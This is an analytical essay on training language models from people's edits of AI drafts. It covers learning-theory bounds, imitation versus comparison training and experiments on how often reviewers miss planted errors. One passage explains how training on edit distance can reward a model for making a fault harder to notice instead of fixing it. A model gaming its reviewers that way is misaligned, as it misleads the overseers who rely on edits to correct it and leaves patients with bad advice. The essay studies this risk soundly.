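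There is also some evidence that systems learn less well when they treat corrections as perfect. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, had people correct the planned movements of robots that handled groceries and household objects. A person might move one point on the robot's path so that a knife passed farther from a bunch of flowers. One learner treated each corrected path as better than the original, and another treated it as the best possible path. The second learner's rankings of possible movements agreed much less with experts' ratings. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the contradictory examples it accumulated. But the two learners also updated their weights differently, so the assumption may not explain the whole difference.

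### What an approved fault does to the bound

When the doctor sends a faulty draft unchanged, $y_t'=y_t$ and the improvement is zero. The slack then has to make up for all the improvement that the definition required:

$$\xi_t=\alpha\,\bigl[U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\bigr]$$

The bound divides slack by $\alpha$, which cancels the $\alpha$ in the slack and leaves the whole missed gain. Suppose the advice on ibuprofen makes a reply 10 points worse than it could be, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The slack is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, and dividing it by 0.5 gives 10 again. If this happens in every round, the bound never falls below 10, however large $T$ becomes.

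It is easier to see why by splitting the draft's shortfall in two:

$$U(y^*)-U(y)=\underbrace{\bigl[U(y^*)-U(y')\bigr]}_{\text{what the editor left}}+\underbrace{\bigl[U(y')-U(y)\bigr]}_{\text{what the editor improved}}$$

Step 3 of the proof limits only how much the editor improves the drafts. If feedback is strictly α-informative with an $\alpha$ of 0.25, the improvement the editor leaves unmade is never more than three times the improvement they make, so when one shrinks to nothing, the other does too. This bound fails when editors approve a fault. The model can then match its editors completely and still write drafts that are 10 points short of the best.

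*Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) also allows negative slack, so an edit that improves the output more than $\alpha$ requires can offset one that improves it less. But this only lowers the average slack and gives the model no information about a fault that nobody edited.

Later work has made the contrast sharper. In the setting of *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (2026), a system recommends an option, and the user picks one from the same set. The total value by which users' choices beat the recommendations grows at most with the square root of the total value users lose by choosing badly. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) has a similar result. So if users lose 10,000 points in all, their mistakes put the system behind their choices by at most 100 points times a constant. But measured against the best options, the system also loses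 the 10,000 points that users missed.

Occasional mistakes matter less. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki, 2026) shows that, for a broad class of problems, the total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are, if users always pick the best option. If an adversary corrupts the feedback in up to $C$ rounds, the limit grows to about $C+1$ times its size. That is a strong result if one doctor in a thousand makes a mistake, but if every doctor overlooks the same fault in every round, $C$ equals the number of rounds and the limit keeps rising.

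### When the corrections dry up

An editor who stops at "good enough" produces this kind of slack. The editor in the earlier example of repeated passes would send a draft without reading it if they knew it had only 3 faults. A model that learned from this editor could improve until its drafts had about 3 faults each, and then it would receive no more corrections.

Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, saw this happen in simulations of a small robotic car driving through houses. The teachers were computer programs that corrected the car only when its choice was worse than theirs by more than some threshold. One of these programs was meant to keep the car away from stairs and chairs. The car came closest to doing this with a threshold of zero, but with the highest threshold it followed the line marking its route regardless of stairs and chairs.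 Elsewhere in the experiments, the researchers noticed that corrections had dwindled while the car was still driving badly, and wrote, "Without corrections, these models cannot improve." They suggest a threshold in the lower half of the range they tried, which gives good behavior without too many corrections.

Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, include such a threshold in the theory itself. Their expert makes one small change at a time and stops when no single change would gain at least $\kappa$. They also change the goal, from writing good drafts to saving the expert's effort, which they measure by the number of changes. For a version of the perceptron that gives heavily edited drafts more weight, they prove that the total number of changes over all rounds is at most

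$$\frac{4R^2\,\lVert w_*\rVert^2}{\kappa^2}$$

Under their assumptions, the expert makes only a limited number of changes in total. That limit depends on $\kappa$, which reflects how reluctant the expert is to make a change. Doubling $\kappa$ cuts the limit to a quarter, so the guarantee looks better when the expert is less careful. Making only small changes can also leave a large error in place. The researchers tested the method on delivery routes that a simulated expert improved by swapping pairs of connections, and a route that no single swap can shorten may still be far from the shortest. Similarly, a doctor who repairs a long reply sentence by sentence can reach a version that no single edit improves, even though a much better reply exists.

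In some of their tests, the expert used a feature that the system couldn't see, so the expert always had something to correct, however long the system trained. A model is in the same position when the doctor adds a laboratory result from a phone call.

### Edits that move towards an ideal

Misra and colleagues take a different approach, which is more relevant to language models because it deals with probabilities instead of single texts. They model an editor as $q(y'\mid x,y)$, the probability of turning the draft $y$ into the final version $y'$. A policy $\pi$ is the probability a model assigns to each possible reply. The ideal policy $\pi_*$ favors replies that need little editing, while staying close to the model that wrote the drafts.

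They make two assumptions about the editor. The balance equation concerns how often editors change one reply into another, compared with how often they do the reverse:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_*(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the patient can receive only two replies, a risky one that says ibuprofen is fine and a safe one that warns against it, and the ideal policy gives the safe reply five times as often as the risky one. The equation holds if editors change 25% of risky replies into safe ones and 5% of safe replies into risky ones.

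The other assumption is that the editor has a chance of at least $\gamma$ of ending up with the best reply, whatever the draft says. In this example, the chance is 25% from a risky draft and 95% from a safe one, so $\gamma$ is 0.25.

From these assumptions Misra and colleagues prove a lemma about how far a round of editing moves a model's replies. They measure the distance between two policies by the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of replies, which ranges from 0 to 1. If $q\circ\pi$ is the policy that results when the editor corrects drafts from $\pi$, then

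$$\lVert q\circ\pi-\pi_*\rVert\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\,\lVert\pi-\pi_*\rVert$$

So with a $\gamma$ of 0.25, one round of editing reduces a distance of 0.8 to at most 0.6.

The proof has two parts. First, the balance equation implies that editing leaves the ideal policy unchanged. For example, if the ideal policy produces 500 safe replies and 100 risky ones, editors turn 25 of the risky replies into safe ones and 25 of the safe replies into risky ones, so the totals stay the same. Comparing edited drafts with the ideal is therefore the same as comparing edited drafts with edited ideal replies. Second, the editor goes straight to the best reply with probability at least $\gamma$, whatever the starting text. That share of the final versions is identical in both cases, so any difference must come from the remaining $1-\gamma$, and editing cannot make that difference larger.

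If a developer could train a model perfectly on the final versions, have editors correct its new drafts, and repeat the process, the distance would fall from 0.8 to at most 0.6, then 0.45, then about 0.34. This requires editors to stay just as careful when the drafts get better.

### Why imitation stalls and comparison need not

Developers often train on a single collection of edits. The bound for imitation training then has two parts. If $\hat\pi$ is the trained model and $n$ the number of examples, then with high probability

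$$\lVert\hat\pi-\pi_*\rVert\ \le\ \frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}+(1-\gamma)\,\lVert\pi_{\text{ref}}-\pi_*\rVert$$

where the distances are averages over prompts and $k$ depends on how many different models the training could produce and how certain the developer wants to be. The first part is the error in copying the final versions, and it shrinks as the data grow. The second part is the distance that remains between the final versions and the ideal, and it doesn't depend on $n$ at all. More data helps the model to copy the editors more exactly, but it doesn't make the editors any better.

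Suppose the drafting model in the two-reply example wrote 300 risky replies and 300 safe ones. Editors turn 75 of the risky replies into safe ones and 15 of the safe replies into risky ones, which leaves 360 safe replies out of 600, or 60%. A model that imitated the edited replies perfectly would give the safe reply 60% of the time, even with 600,000 examples, when the ideal is 83%.

Comparison training uses only the 90 replies that editors changed. They changed 75 from risky to safe and 15 from safe to risky, a ratio of five to one. In the version of DPO that Misra and colleagues analyze, the model learns to prefer the safe reply by the same ratio, so it gives the safe reply 83% of the time, which is the ideal. Editors left 225 of the 300 risky drafts unchanged, but those drafts had no effect on the training. This is why the bound for comparison training has no leftover term. Given enough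 examples, the error can become as small as the developer likes. Misra and colleagues' experiments with simulated editors fit this only in part.

But comparison needs two other things. One is coverage, meaning the pairs must include enough of the differences that matter for the replies the new model will give. If no draft or final version suggests a painkilling gel instead of tablets, the pairs can't show whether doctors would prefer the gel. Misra and colleagues expect good coverage when the new model stays close to the one that wrote the drafts. When coverage is poor, the new model needs more examples.

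The other is the balance equation, which is a strong assumption. It doesn't account for edits that are easier in one direction. Most doctors might want a warning in the reply, but deleting one takes a second and writing one takes a minute. Suppose they delete the warning from 20% of the drafts that have one and add it to 5% of those that don't. If half the drafts have a warning, four times as many edits remove it as add it, and comparison training teaches the model to leave it out. Wang and colleagues suspected that NVIDIA's editors shortened responses for much the same reason.

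To show that their assumptions can all hold at once, Misra and colleagues construct an editor whose final version doesn't depend on the draft. Such an editor is immune to anchoring. It seems to have little in common with the doctor, whose 23-word reply kept 21 words of the draft.

### A fault that nobody removes

Suppose editors never change the risky advice on ibuprofen and never add it to a safe reply. If the best reply is the safe one, editors cannot reach it from a risky draft, so $\gamma$ is zero. The factor $1-\gamma$ is then 1, and the bound for imitation allows the trained model to be as far from the ideal as the model that wrote the drafts. The simplest form of the bound uses the lowest $\gamma$ for any prompt, so one such prompt is enough to make the factor 1. Misra and colleagues also give a form that averages over prompts, which is weakened less if such prompts are rare.

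Comparison has the same problem. The left side of the balance equation is now zero divided by zero. Multiplying out gives $0=0$, which holds no matter how much better the safe reply is. Coverage fails because there are no pairs in which one text has the fault and the other doesn't, so the model can't learn the difference.

Training on edit distance is worse, because it rewards every draft that comes back unchanged. In fact Misra and colleagues define the ideal policy by the cost of editing. If $c(x,y)$ is the average amount of editing that a reply receives, then

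$$\pi_*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that doctors never edit the risky reply but usually trim the wording of the safe one, so the risky reply has an average cost of 0 and the safe one has an average cost of 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the drafting model is equally likely to write either, the ideal policy gives the risky reply 88% of the time. The risky reply is then the "best" one under the theory. All the bounds could be correct, and a model could come arbitrarily close to this ideal, while giving more and more patients bad advice.

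This target suits Misra and colleagues' purpose, which is to save users work. Their bound for the cost method requires drafts that cover the good replies and a cost that is simple enough to predict, but not the balance equation or a minimum $\gamma$. Often the easiest way to reduce editing is to write a better draft. A reply whose only fault goes unnoticed and a flawless reply that nobody edits both have an edit distance of zero. But edit distance favors a hidden fault over an obvious one, and over a good passage that editors like to tinker with. A model can reduce edits just as much by making a fault harder to notice as by removing it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever reduces the edits.

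If only one doctor in 50 corrected the ibuprofen advice, imitation would still mostly copy the fault, because 98% of the final versions from risky drafts would contain it. Comparison training would have something to learn from, because every pair in which the two texts differed on this point would favor the safe reply, as long as no doctor added the fault. The bound for the preference perceptron also holds when editors improve drafts only on average. If the advice is the only fault, one doctor in 50 amounts to an $\alpha$ of 0.02. Reaching the same guarantee would then take up to 2,500 times as many rounds as it would if every doctor caught the fault. If no doctor caught it, no number of rounds would be enough.

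## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a machine's errors

The first of the four claims was that the editor saw every fault. Researchers can test this by putting known errors into a machine's output and counting how many reviewers catch. When reviewers miss some, the usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But people also miss errors in other people's writing and their own, so a low catch rate alone doesn't show that reviewers trusted the machine too much.

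### Ten tables of emissions

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people living in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. (Scope 3 covers emissions from a company's supply chain, except those from the energy it buys.) The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how.

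Everybody saw the same ten tables. The same three always came first, and the other seven followed in random order, four of them with a wrong figure. Beck and colleagues scored people only on these seven. They also varied three things at random, which made eight groups:

- Half the participants had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a figure. The others only had to reject it.
- For half, the first three figures were all wrong. For the others, they were all right.
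- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Only the first of these made a clear difference. People who had to supply the right value let more wrong figures through, as the theory of stopping would predict when a correction takes more effort, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. They were slightly more accurate in the raw comparison, at 68% against 66%, but a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent found no difference in accuracy. Some of them probably rejected fewer figures to avoid the extra work, but people who have to look up the right value will also sometimes find that the machine's figure was correct.

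A gap of two percentage points over seven tables is about one extra right answer for every seven people. Neither score is impressive, since someone who rejected all seven figures without reading them would have scored 57%. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group should judge the figures and a second group should correct the ones the first rejects, which is roughly how NVIDIA divided the work between commenters and editors.

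Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no noticeable difference to how careful people were. Their existing views of AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had filled in a survey on AI and automation. Those with less favorable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favorable views.

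This pattern is the experiment's best evidence of automation bias, because no group worked without the machine's suggestions. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so the skeptics may have differed in some other way, but the pattern remained after the regression's adjustments. If it also holds for editing, the quality of a developer's data depends partly on who volunteers to edit. People who like AI are probably more willing to work from its drafts.

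### Faulty replies to patients

Doctors have more training than crowd workers reading emissions tables, and more reason to care about being wrong. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. The test was a simulation, as PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

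Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts. One misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and only five noticed the child's emergency.

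Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five must have changed something else in the draft and left the error in. Some dangerous advice would therefore remain even if a developer discarded the unedited drafts and trained only on edited replies because a doctor has at least read those.

After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have relaxed because most of the drafts were fine, which is plausible. Beck and colleagues found no such effect, but their three good examples may have been too few to make anyone complacent. All 20 physicians in Biro's study worked from AI drafts, so it can't show how many would have recognized the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves.

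### With and without a draft

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) examines audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what a video shows. Thirty people with no experience of writing it worked on five videos of about two minutes each. Each person described one video from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four. Two of these drafts came from a bare instruction to describe the scene, and two came from a system that followed professional guidelines. The drafts already had plenty of errors, so the researchers didn't plant any.

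People took about 14 minutes to finish a video when they started with a better draft, compared with about 31 minutes with a poorer draft and 38 minutes from scratch. They also kept about 93% of what the better drafts offered, by a measure that counts changes to both wording and timing.

One cooking video displayed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, and both drafts left it out. Of the 16 people who worked from scratch, 14 included it, compared with 5 of the 8 who had the better draft and only 1 of the 6 who had the poorer one. It seems that a draft can stop people from noticing an omission, even when the missing words are on the screen. The poorer draft did more harm here, perhaps because people were busy fixing its other errors, whereas in the earlier example of repeated passes the better draft led to a worse final version.

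Details that were present but slightly wrong were much harder to catch. In an origami video, the better draft said to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a 90-degree turn, and 1 of 13 editors corrected it. In a video about neurons, the better draft placed a circle around the center of the neuron, when the circle was around the center of only one section. Two of 15 editors changed the description, one by deleting a single word. Nobody described these two videos from scratch, so the same people might have made similar mistakes on their own.

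Some edits introduced new faults. One draft described fritters "with chili sauce", and an editor changed this to say that they could be served with ketchup. The video showed only a red sauce. The system had taken "chili sauce" from the video's written description on YouTube, which the editing screen didn't display. In the clinical notes that Jeong and colleagues studied, editors added facts that weren't available to the model. Here the editor lacked information that the model had, and replaced a well-founded detail with a guess. Comparison training on this pair would train the model to favor the guess.

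Do and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and few people edited each video, so the cases show what can happen but give a poor estimate of how often it does.

### Which errors get through

The experiments agree that the kind of error makes a large difference:

| Fault | Reviewers who caught it | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt value | 82% | Beck and colleagues |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% | Beck and colleagues |
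| Value that breaks a definition | 31% | Beck and colleagues |
| Misspelt name of a medication | at most 35% | Biro and colleagues |
| Overlooked signs of a blood clot | at most 35% | Biro and colleagues |
| Overlooked emergency in a child | 25% | Biro and colleagues |
| Missing baking powder | 6 of 14 | Do and colleagues |
| Wrong angle in a folding instruction | 1 of 13 | Do and colleagues |

Reviewers miss some slips as well as errors of substance. Most of Beck's participants noticed when two digits in a figure were swapped, but most of the physicians missed a typo in a drug's name. Beck's participants had to judge only one number and had the right one in a table on the same screen, whereas the physicians had to read whole letters and nothing directed them to the misspelt word. An error seems easiest to catch when the reviewer knows where to look and has something to compare it with.

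The errors of definition show that reviewers can miss a mistake even when the information they need is on the screen. Beck and colleagues printed the rules at the bottom of every screen, and 69% of reviewers still accepted a figure that broke them. Misplaced trust probably doesn't fully explain this. For one table, about the company BlackBerry, the machine's figure was right, but recognizing this required knowing about two different ways of counting emissions from purchased energy. Only 21% accepted it. If reviewers had simply been deferring to the machine, most of them would have accepted the figure. They didn't understand the rule, so they made mistakes both when the machine was wrong and when it was right.

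With only ten tables, each of Beck's catch rates depends on very few examples, and a different misspelt figure might have been harder to spot. If the rates are roughly right, reviewers given drafts with 100 misspelt values and 100 values that break a definition would leave 18 of the first kind and 69 of the second. The final versions would have fewer than half as many faults as the drafts, but errors of definition would make up about four fifths of those that remained, up from half. A model that imitated the final versions would learn that mixture.

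Comparison training could still learn from the 31 definition errors that reviewers caught, but more slowly. If no reviewer ever adds the fault, the bound for the preference perceptron implies that learning to avoid a fault that 31% of reviewers fix could take up to seven times as many rounds as learning to avoid one that 82% fix. The BlackBerry table is a worse problem, because most of the corrections there would replace a right value with a wrong one.

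*For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes, suggests that omissions are particularly hard to identify because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there. It also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of those notes have two advantages over a doctor reading a fluent reply to a patient: speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and a clinician who was in the room knows roughly what the note should contain.

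None of these catch rates shows whether a reviewer overlooked an error or saw it and let it pass. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, to which they had added 13 serious errors such as reversed numbers and negated statements. Six translators worked on plain text. The other 18 saw highlights on words likely to be wrong, and they edited 16 to 20% more of the planted errors. A highlight makes an error easier to notice but no easier to fix, so the translators working on plain text probably overlooked at least some of the errors they left.

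Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, so people may be poor judges of what they overlook. Highlights can also encourage unnecessary changes. The Italian translators who saw them edited more than twice as much text as those who didn't, although the Dutch translators edited less.

### Do reviewers get worse as they tire?

Beck's participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three screens and 48 seconds on each of the rest. The first three tables were always the same ones and may have taken longer to read, and people were still learning the task, so the drop in time isn't clear evidence that their attention declined. The software didn't record the order of the other seven tables, so it's impossible to check whether accuracy fell.

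Longer sessions give a better test of whether accuracy declines over time. *What impacts success in proofreading?* (Vitello, 2022) reviews experiments that compared proofreading on screen and on paper, two of which tracked accuracy over time. In a 1987 experiment by Wilkinson, 24 people proofread for 50 minutes. On screen, they missed about 25% of the errors in the first ten minutes and about 38% in the last ten. On paper, they missed between about 22% and 25% throughout. In a 1984 experiment by Gould and a colleague, 24 clerk-typists proofread for six hour-long periods and missed about 30 to 35% of the spelling errors throughout, both on screen and on paper. Both experiments used green monochrome screens, so old screens alone don't explain why accuracy declined in only one of them.

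Radiologists are a useful comparison because they also search for rare faults. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for broken bones in 60 cases, before and after a day of clinical work. Their area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, fell modestly from 0.885 to 0.852. Given one case with a fracture and one without, they would rank the two correctly about 88.5% of the time before work and 85.2% after it. In *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, 23 readers blinked for longer, a sign of tiredness, as they worked through 40 breast scans, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

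The largest study took place in ordinary clinical practice. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analyzed how 360 experts read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The researchers compared mammograms that an expert read soon after a break with those the same expert read later, up to the 200th in a row. The experts' cancer detection rate didn't change significantly, but they recalled fewer women for further tests, from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th mammogram, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also got faster, from 74 seconds per woman to 55.

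The result on cancer detection is less precise than you might expect from such a large study, because cancer is rare. The estimated change in the odds of detection was tiny for every five extra mammograms, but over 200 mammograms the range of uncertainty runs from odds about 21% lower to odds about 3% higher. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also discuss, found that detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases while false alarms fell by 19%. So experts may miss slightly more as a session goes on, but they more clearly become reluctant to raise an alarm. Editors may well do the same. If a doctor makes fewer changes late in the day, the reason may be more missed faults, fewer needless edits, or both.

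The evidence is mixed on whether paid annotators get less accurate as they work. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) asked experts and crowd workers to judge whether social network profiles were fake. Everybody sped up as they went along. The experts stayed as accurate, but the crowd workers' accuracy tended to fall. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowd workers' quality stayed consistent for as long as they worked on a task. Crowd workers can usually stop when they are tired or bored, which may explain why those who continue do well.

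These results apply only partly to editing. Wilkinson's and Gould's participants looked for slips such as misspellings, which are rare in text from current language models. The mammogram readers were specialists who chose their own pace and breaks, while a doctor answering messages between appointments may not be able to choose either. Above all, these experiments measured whether people noticed a fault, and participants didn't have to repair it. A tired editor might see that a paragraph is misleading but leave it alone because rewriting it is too much work. Beck's finding that people object less when they have to supply the answer hints at this, but it doesn't involve fatigue.

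Tiredness seems to matter less than the kind of fault, though the measures differ too much for an exact comparison. The largest decline here is Wilkinson's 13 percentage points, and most of the other results show a far smaller decline or none. By contrast, Beck's catch rates for misspelt values and errors of definition differ by 51 points. Giving editors more breaks is probably a good idea, but it won't help them recognize a fault they don't understand.

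### Planted errors and real stakes

Planting errors lets researchers calculate a catch rate, because they know how many errors there were. A record of ordinary editing shows which errors people corrected, but not how many they missed. However, somebody has to choose the planted errors. Two of Biro's four involved medical emergencies, and the rate at which physicians missed them, two thirds overall, may not apply to the errors a particular system makes. Errors were also common in these experiments, occurring in more than half of Beck's scored figures and in 4 of Biro's 18 drafts. If people check less carefully when errors are rare, they will catch a smaller share of them from a system that seldom makes any.

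The participants also knew that nobody would suffer if they were wrong, so they lacked one of real editors' main incentives to be careful. Beck's bonus was a poor substitute because it was worth only 7.5 pence to the average participant. Real stakes might make the physicians more careful in the clinic, but interruptions and a queue of other patients could still make their catch rate lower than in the simulation. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point to evidence that radiologists' performance in experiments doesn't reflect their performance in practice.

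Researchers can sometimes plant errors in real work. Airports routinely add images of simulated weapons to the x-rays that their screeners check. In one study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes detected as many of these images as screeners who worked for the usual 20. A hospital could likewise add a few faulty drafts to a doctor's normal queue, provided it stopped those replies before they reached a patient.

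## Experiments on how far the draft shapes the final version

Even when editors catch every error, anchoring may still pull the final version towards the draft.

### From a wheel of fortune to a draft

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiment in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among people whose wheel stopped at 65. The starting numbers differed by 55 points and the median estimates by 20, about 36% as much, even though everybody had seen the number come from a wheel. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

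Another of their experiments is closer to editing. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people worked out the first few steps and then adjusted upward from that partial result, but not far enough.

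A draft is also a partial result that an editor adjusts. But unlike a number from a wheel, a draft contains useful information, and an editor who keeps a good sentence isn't making a mistake. Staying close to a draft is a problem only if the editor would otherwise have preferred something else, which is much harder to show.

In the invented case of the doctor's reply, the draft could affect the final version in three ways:

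- The doctor keeps the draft's wording, although they would normally write something warmer.
- The doctor never considers an option that is missing from the draft, such as a painkilling gel.
- The doctor worries less about ibuprofen after reading that it is fine.

When the draft's wording carries over into the final version, imitation training trains the model on its own style, which may do little harm. Missing content is worse, because neither text contains any trace of it. A changed opinion is the hardest to detect, because the doctor would now defend the ibuprofen advice if a developer asked.

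### Personal letters that still resemble AI text

The best evidence on wording comes from tasks in which people want to sound like themselves. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people each choose six such tasks, including wedding vows, eulogies and apology letters. For every text, participants first noted details such as where the couple met, inventing them to protect their privacy. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, an OpenAI model turned their notes into drafts of about 150 words, and participants spent at least two minutes editing each draft to sound like their own writing.

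To compare styles, the researchers used LUAR, a model that converts a text into a list of numbers. Its developers trained it on writing by many authors so that texts by the same person get similar lists, even when the subjects differ. The similarity of two texts with lists $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. The researchers checked the measure by testing whether LUAR could match one of a participant's unassisted texts to the other among 81 candidates. It ranked the right text first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. So the measure picks up personal style but misses a lot.

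They reported differences as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

| What the researchers compared | $g$ |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the person's unassisted writing, after editing and before | 0.55 |
| Similarity to AI text, after editing and before | −0.41 |
| Edited text's similarity to the person's unassisted writing and to AI text | −1.43 |
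| Similarity between different people's texts, edited and unassisted | 1.42 |
| Similarity between different people's texts, edited and unedited drafts | −0.69 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.55 means that the average edited text was more like its editor's own writing than about 71% of the drafts were. Editing also moved the texts towards the editor's own style more than towards other people's. But the −1.43 means that the edited texts' average similarity to their editors' own writing was lower than about 92% of the scores for similarity to AI text.

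The change looks smaller in the raw scores. On tasks where participants considered style most important, editing raised similarity to their own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered similarity to AI text from 0.73 to 0.69. Part of the remaining gap between the two scores arises because AI text is uniform, while a person's own writing may vary considerably between, for example, wedding vows and an apology letter. However, the researchers excluded anyone who never edited a draft, so the results may understate how much AI style people in general leave in their final versions.

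Editing also left people sounding more like one another. Participants' edited texts were closer in style to other participants' edited texts than to their own unassisted writing ($g$ = 1.14). The text they left unchanged all came from the same model, although each person made their own edits.

The extent and effect of people's edits varied. One person changed about a third of the words in an apology to a friend, using British spellings and asides such as "to put it mildly". A program that detects AI writing rated the draft almost certainly machine-written and the edited version almost certainly human-written. Another person changed about 9% of the words in a set of wedding vows, replacing "My love" with "My soon to be husband" and "quick wit" with "love". The detector's score didn't change, and the measured similarity to the person's own writing fell slightly.

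### Two drafts of the same abstract

Baumler's participants edited only AI drafts, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed as close to a draft by another person. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of draft in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. They had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each of 45 published computer science papers. Then 297 people with a background in the field each edited three abstracts to get them past reviewers. They received $15, and another $15 if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their three abstracts. Some edited the published abstracts and others the AI versions, and half of each group knew the source.

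| Abstract | Average edit when editors didn't know the source | Average edit when they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the paper's authors | 310 characters | 248 characters |
| Written by AI | 245 characters | 211 characters |

Editors who didn't know the source changed AI abstracts less. They also rated these abstracts as more readable, and people edited less when they found a text readable. The theory of stopping predicts this, because another pass over a smooth text seems unlikely to improve it much. Editors with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more, perhaps because they were better at noticing problems in fluent text.

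This experiment offers some support for the claim that another draft would have led to an equally good text, one of the four claims behind trusting a final version. When editors didn't know the source, reviewers accepted 73% of the edited human abstracts and 71% of the edited AI ones, a difference well within chance. However, the reviewers compared each version with the published abstract, which was also the text that editors of the human abstracts had started from, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

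The final versions still differed, though they may have been equally acceptable. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analyzed the keystrokes from the same experiment and scored the abstracts on features of their grammar and word order. Before editing, the AI abstracts made it clearer who did what and used simpler sentences, while the human abstracts connected their sentences better. All three differences remained significant after editing. Based on the reported averages, roughly 60 to 80% of each difference remained, compared with 36% in the wheel experiment. This shows that the starting draft still had a large influence on the final version, even when editors had money at stake. The percentages don't measure bias, however, because the editors had good reasons to keep most of a sound abstract.

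Da Silva and colleagues also found that editing helped the weakest passages and lowered the scores of the strongest. Some of this would happen anyway, since almost any rewording of a passage with an unusually high score tends to bring the score closer to average. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that every edit improves the text.

### When editors know that AI wrote the draft

In practice, most people who correct AI drafts know that an AI wrote them. Hazra and colleagues conclude that AI abstracts received more extensive edits when editors knew the source, but the average amount of editing fell slightly, from 245 characters to 211, a difference that could easily be chance. The clear effect was on human abstracts, which people edited less when they knew an expert had written them. Among people editing AI abstracts, those willing to use AI themselves were the ones who edited less when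 they knew the source.

The kind of editing changed more than the amount, though only for some people. Da Silva and colleagues divided the keystrokes into bursts of work on one part of the text and sorted the bursts by type. Substitution swaps wording in place, and restructuring reworks whole sentences or more. Among editors with a master's degree or higher, who accounted for 37% of the data, knowing the source had opposite effects on the two kinds of abstract:

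| Abstract | Type of edit | Share when editors didn't know the source | Share when they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Restructuring | 38% | 22% |
| AI | Substitution | 23% | 41% |
| Human | Restructuring | 25% | 36% |
| Human | Substitution | 36% | 18% |

Less educated editors showed no significant change in either type, though they cut less from AI abstracts when they knew the source.

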